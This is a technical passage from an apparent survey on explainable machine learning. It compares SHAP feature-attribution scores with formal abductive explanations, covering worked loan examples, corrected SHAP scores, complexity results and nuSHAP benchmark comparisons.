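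Classifiers trained on data show similar problems. Huang and Marques-Silva trained decision trees on six public datasets with yes/no features and examined every possible input. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for between 3.1 and 59.4 per cent of the inputs, depending on the dataset. The SHAP tool, which estimates the scores, ranked the features in the same order as the exact scores for only 3.5 per cent of the 3,200 inputs.

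In a follow-up study, Huang and Marques-Silva tested two decision trees published by others. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 151 of 768 cases (20 per cent) for a tree for diagnosing meningitis, and in 82 of 486 cases (17 per cent) for a textbook tree for classifying fruit as ripe or unripe. For one patient, the AXps were {age, vomiting} and {age, zone of residence}. Vomiting and zone each scored 0.045, while an irrelevant feature, the absence of small bleeding spots under the skin, scored −0.143, which is larger in magnitude. For five decision diagrams built from public data, the same misordering occurred in 11.5 to 33.3 per cent of cases.

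All these figures rest on the assumption that every input is equally likely. They also come from small classifiers, because exact scores are impractical to compute for most large ones. However, Huang and Marques-Silva prove in their refutation paper that functions with each of these problems exist for any number of features above two or three.

### Models with numerical outputs

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, studied models that predict a number, because the trouble might come from treating classes as the numbers 0 and 1. For these models, a set of features is a weak AXp if fixing their values keeps the output within a small chosen distance of its original value. Their simplest model has two yes/no features and a nonzero constant α.

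| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 − 6α |
| 0 | 1 | 1 + 2α |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **1** | **1** | **1** |

For the input (1, 1), fixing feature 1 guarantees the output 1, so {1} is the only AXp and feature 2 is irrelevant. The expected output is 1 − α with nothing fixed, 1 with feature 1 fixed, 1 + α with feature 2 fixed, and 1 with both fixed. Feature 1 adds α if it comes first and −α if it comes second, so it scores 0. Feature 2 adds 2α if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so it scores α. Increasing α therefore raises the irrelevant feature's score without limit.

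This model jumps between a few values, while many real models change gradually. A model is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than a fixed constant times the change in its input. Researchers train models to have this property to protect them against adversarial examples. Létoffé and colleagues constructed a Lipschitz-continuous model over two features between 0 and 2 that has the same four expected outputs, and therefore the same two misleading scores. They also describe how to make the model differentiable as many times as desired by replacing its sharp edges with polynomials that preserve the averages.

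These constructions prove that smoothness does not prevent the problem. They don't show how often trained models have it, because the researchers chose the formulas to produce it. The word "pervasively" in the title describes the range of affected model types better than the frequency of failures.

### What the scores measure instead

The obvious reply is that SHAP and relevancy measure different things, so neither can refute the other. SHAP scores divide a difference among the features of an instance, and they always add up to the output for that instance minus the average output. The rejected applicant's scores sum to −1/2, because her output is 0 and the average approval rate is 1/2. Relevancy concerns only what guarantees the rejection.

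On this reading, a positive score for savings is reasonable. The bank approves five of the eight applicants with savings but only three of the eight without, so having savings counts in her favour, even though it was not enough. The 2010 claim also holds if "influence" means any effect on the expected output, since a feature that the classifier never uses always scores 0. Savings are irrelevant to this decision but useful to the classifier, and SHAP scores reflect that usefulness.

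The same reading explains one of the most extreme cases that Huang and Marques-Silva found. A classifier with four yes/no features returns class 1 whenever feature 1 is present, and for most inputs without it. The input (0, 0, 0, 1) has class 1, and its only AXp is {2, 3, 4}. Each of these features scores 0.120, while the irrelevant feature 1 scores −0.172, the largest score in absolute value. The negative sign correctly indicates that lacking feature 1 counted against class 1. But someone who looked only at absolute values would conclude that the absence of feature 1 was the main reason for the decision.

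Huang and Marques-Silva reject the objection in their follow-up study. They argue that no sensible meaning of importance could give 0 to a feature that decides the outcome and the largest score to one that plays no part in any explanation. They add that minimal adversarial examples, which don't depend on the idea of a sufficient set, also contain only relevant features. Their first experiments suggested that versions of SHAP that compare the input with one reference input instead of an average have even more of the same problems.

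The rejoinder is convincing about scores of 0. Even someone who wants average contributions would be wrong to conclude from a score of 0 that a feature contributed nothing, because positive and negative contributions may have cancelled. The rejoinder is less convincing about irrelevant features with other scores. The second step of the original argument treats "in no AXp or CXp" as "without influence", but the applicant's savings do have influence, since, as noted earlier, an income gets her the loan only if she keeps them.

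SHAP scores also depend on who else applies. Suppose that 90 per cent of applicants had an income, with the other features still evenly split and independent. The score of the rejected applicant's savings would rise from 1/12 to 3/20, and the score of her missing guarantor would go from −1/12 to −1/20. Savings, the irrelevant feature, would then have a score three times as large in absolute value as the relevant one, although neither she nor the bank's rule had changed. Scores that vary in this way are appropriate for comparing her with a typical applicant, but not for finding out what guaranteed the rejection.

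Another defence of SHAP is based on its use in practice. He and Shaposhnik, quoted in a 2026 overview by Létoffé and colleagues, acknowledge SHAP's limitations but point to its proven usefulness, its part in discoveries in leading journals and the original paper's more than 34,000 citations. Létoffé and colleagues answer that popularity can't establish rigour and call for a reassessment of the main conclusions in publications that rely on SHAP. Citations are poor evidence, but successful discoveries are better evidence, since a score can point researchers to a useful variable without identifying a sufficient set. Reassessment is most needed where researchers used SHAP to claim that certain features determined a particular decision.

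### Scores built on abductive explanations

Two other scores pass the relevancy test by design. One is formal feature attribution, the share of AXps that contain a feature. The other applies Shapley's rule to a different game, in which a set of features has value 1 if it is a weak AXp and 0 otherwise. Létoffé and colleagues call the results corrected SHAP scores.

| Feature | Status | SHAP score | Share of AXps | Corrected SHAP score |
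|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 income | necessary | −3/8 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 2 savings | irrelevant | +1/12 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 guarantor | relevant | −1/12 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 4 clean record | relevant | −1/8 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

The corrected score is the probability that a feature completes the guarantee when someone fixes the features in random order. For the rejected applicant, only the order of income, guarantor and record matters. Income completes the guarantee unless it comes first of the three, so its score is 2/3. If income comes first, whichever of the other two comes next completes the guarantee.

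A share of AXps equal to 0 means "irrelevant" by definition. A corrected score of 0 also means "irrelevant", for two reasons. By the removal test, a feature is relevant exactly when fixing it completes the guarantee in at least one order of fixing the features, which gives it a positive contribution. By monotonicity, fixing another feature never destroys a guarantee, so no negative contribution can cancel the positive ones.

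The two scores can differ a great deal. Suppose a bank approves anyone who has either a guarantor or all of 19 other items. For an applicant with all 20, the AXps are the guarantor alone and the 19 items together, so each feature's share of AXps is 1/2. The corrected score is 19/20 for the guarantor and only 1/380 for each other item, because an item completes the guarantee of approval only if the other 18 come before it and the guarantor comes last. This better describes how much the bank relied on the guarantor. Another remedy, which Huang and Marques-Silva suggested in 2023, is to count AXps but give more weight to the smaller ones.

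The corrected score is the same whether it is built from weak AXps or weak CXps. By the complement rule, a feature that completes a weak AXp in one order completes a weak CXp in the reverse order. But switching from AXps to CXps does change the share of explanations that contain a feature. For the rejected applicant, income belongs to both AXps but only one of her two CXps, so its share would fall from 1 to 1/2.

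Both AXp-based scores also work for classes without numerical values. SHAP needs numbers to average, so for a classifier that names animals, someone would have to code "fly", "beetle" and "bee" as numbers, and the choice of code would affect the scores. But the AXp-based scores leave out information that SHAP provides. They are never negative, so they can't show that the applicant's savings counted in her favour. They also don't distinguish a set that makes rejection 99 per cent likely from one that makes it 50 per cent likely.

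### The cost of passing the test

Computing any score that passes the test is at least as hard as deciding relevancy, and computing the share of AXps can be harder still. Yu, Farr and colleagues (2023) prove in *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* that computing this share is #P-hard even when all the CXps are given and each contains only two features.

The reason is that the share can reveal how many AXps there are. Suppose a bank has a list of pairs of items and approves anyone who has both items in some pair. For an applicant with no items, the pairs are the CXps. Let N be the number of AXps, which is #P-hard to count. Now add a new item u and pair it with every old item. An AXp of the new decision is either u together with an old AXp, or all the old items without u. The share for u is therefore N/(N + 1), which determines N. With the earlier bank's ten separate pairs, N is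 1,024 and the share is 1,024/1,025. (The proof that Yu and colleagues print uses a different construction and overlooks some of the AXps in it, but this shorter argument confirms their result.)

Yu and colleagues therefore estimate the shares from a growing list of AXps and can stop at any time. Their program first searches for CXps, reversing the roles of the two kinds of explanation in the alternating algorithm described earlier. Each failed candidate for a CXp yields a new AXp. The AXps found early are usually varied, so they give good estimates. Later, the search finds mostly CXps, so when new AXps become rare, the program switches to searching for them directly.

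*A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* extends the method to finite automata, which accept or reject words, and treats the letter positions as features. One automaton in the paper rejects the word "accc". The AXps are positions {1, 2} and {1, 4}, so the first letter gets a share of 1, the second and fourth get 1/2 each, and the third gets 0.

Létoffé and colleagues describe the exact computation of corrected SHAP scores as an open problem. Their tool, nuSHAP, estimates the scores from random orders of the features. A feature that completes a guarantee in even one of these orders is certainly relevant, but a feature with an estimate of 0 may also be relevant, because the sample can miss the orders in which it completes a guarantee. In the example with 19 items, 100 random orders would miss any given item about three times in four.

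For complex models, nuSHAP checks the guarantee only on a sample of inputs, so its scores reflect relevancy relative to that sample. On the earlier sample of five loan applicants, the rejected applicant's savings would get a corrected score of 1/12, the same as her missing guarantor.

Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP with the SHAP tool on ten tabular datasets and one of handwritten digits, giving both tools the same samples. They measured how well the two top-five rankings agreed on a scale from 0 to 1, with the highest ranks weighted most. The table shows some of the averages. Each range in it covers rankings by SHAP's signed scores and by their absolute values.

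| Dataset | Classifier | Mean agreement | Seconds, SHAP | Seconds, nuSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | decision tree | 0.84 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Adult (income) | logistic regression | 0.31–0.37 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Connect Four | nearest neighbours | 0.19–0.21 | 21.7 | 4.5 |
| Handwritten digits | convolutional network | 0.00 | 281.3 | 48.9 |

They conclude that the two tools' results are essentially uncorrelated, which is true of the digits but clearly not of the iris data. nuSHAP was faster on six of the 11 datasets, mostly those where SHAP was slow. Low agreement shows that the choice of score matters in practice, but not which ranking serves people better, and the experiment didn't test either ranking on users.
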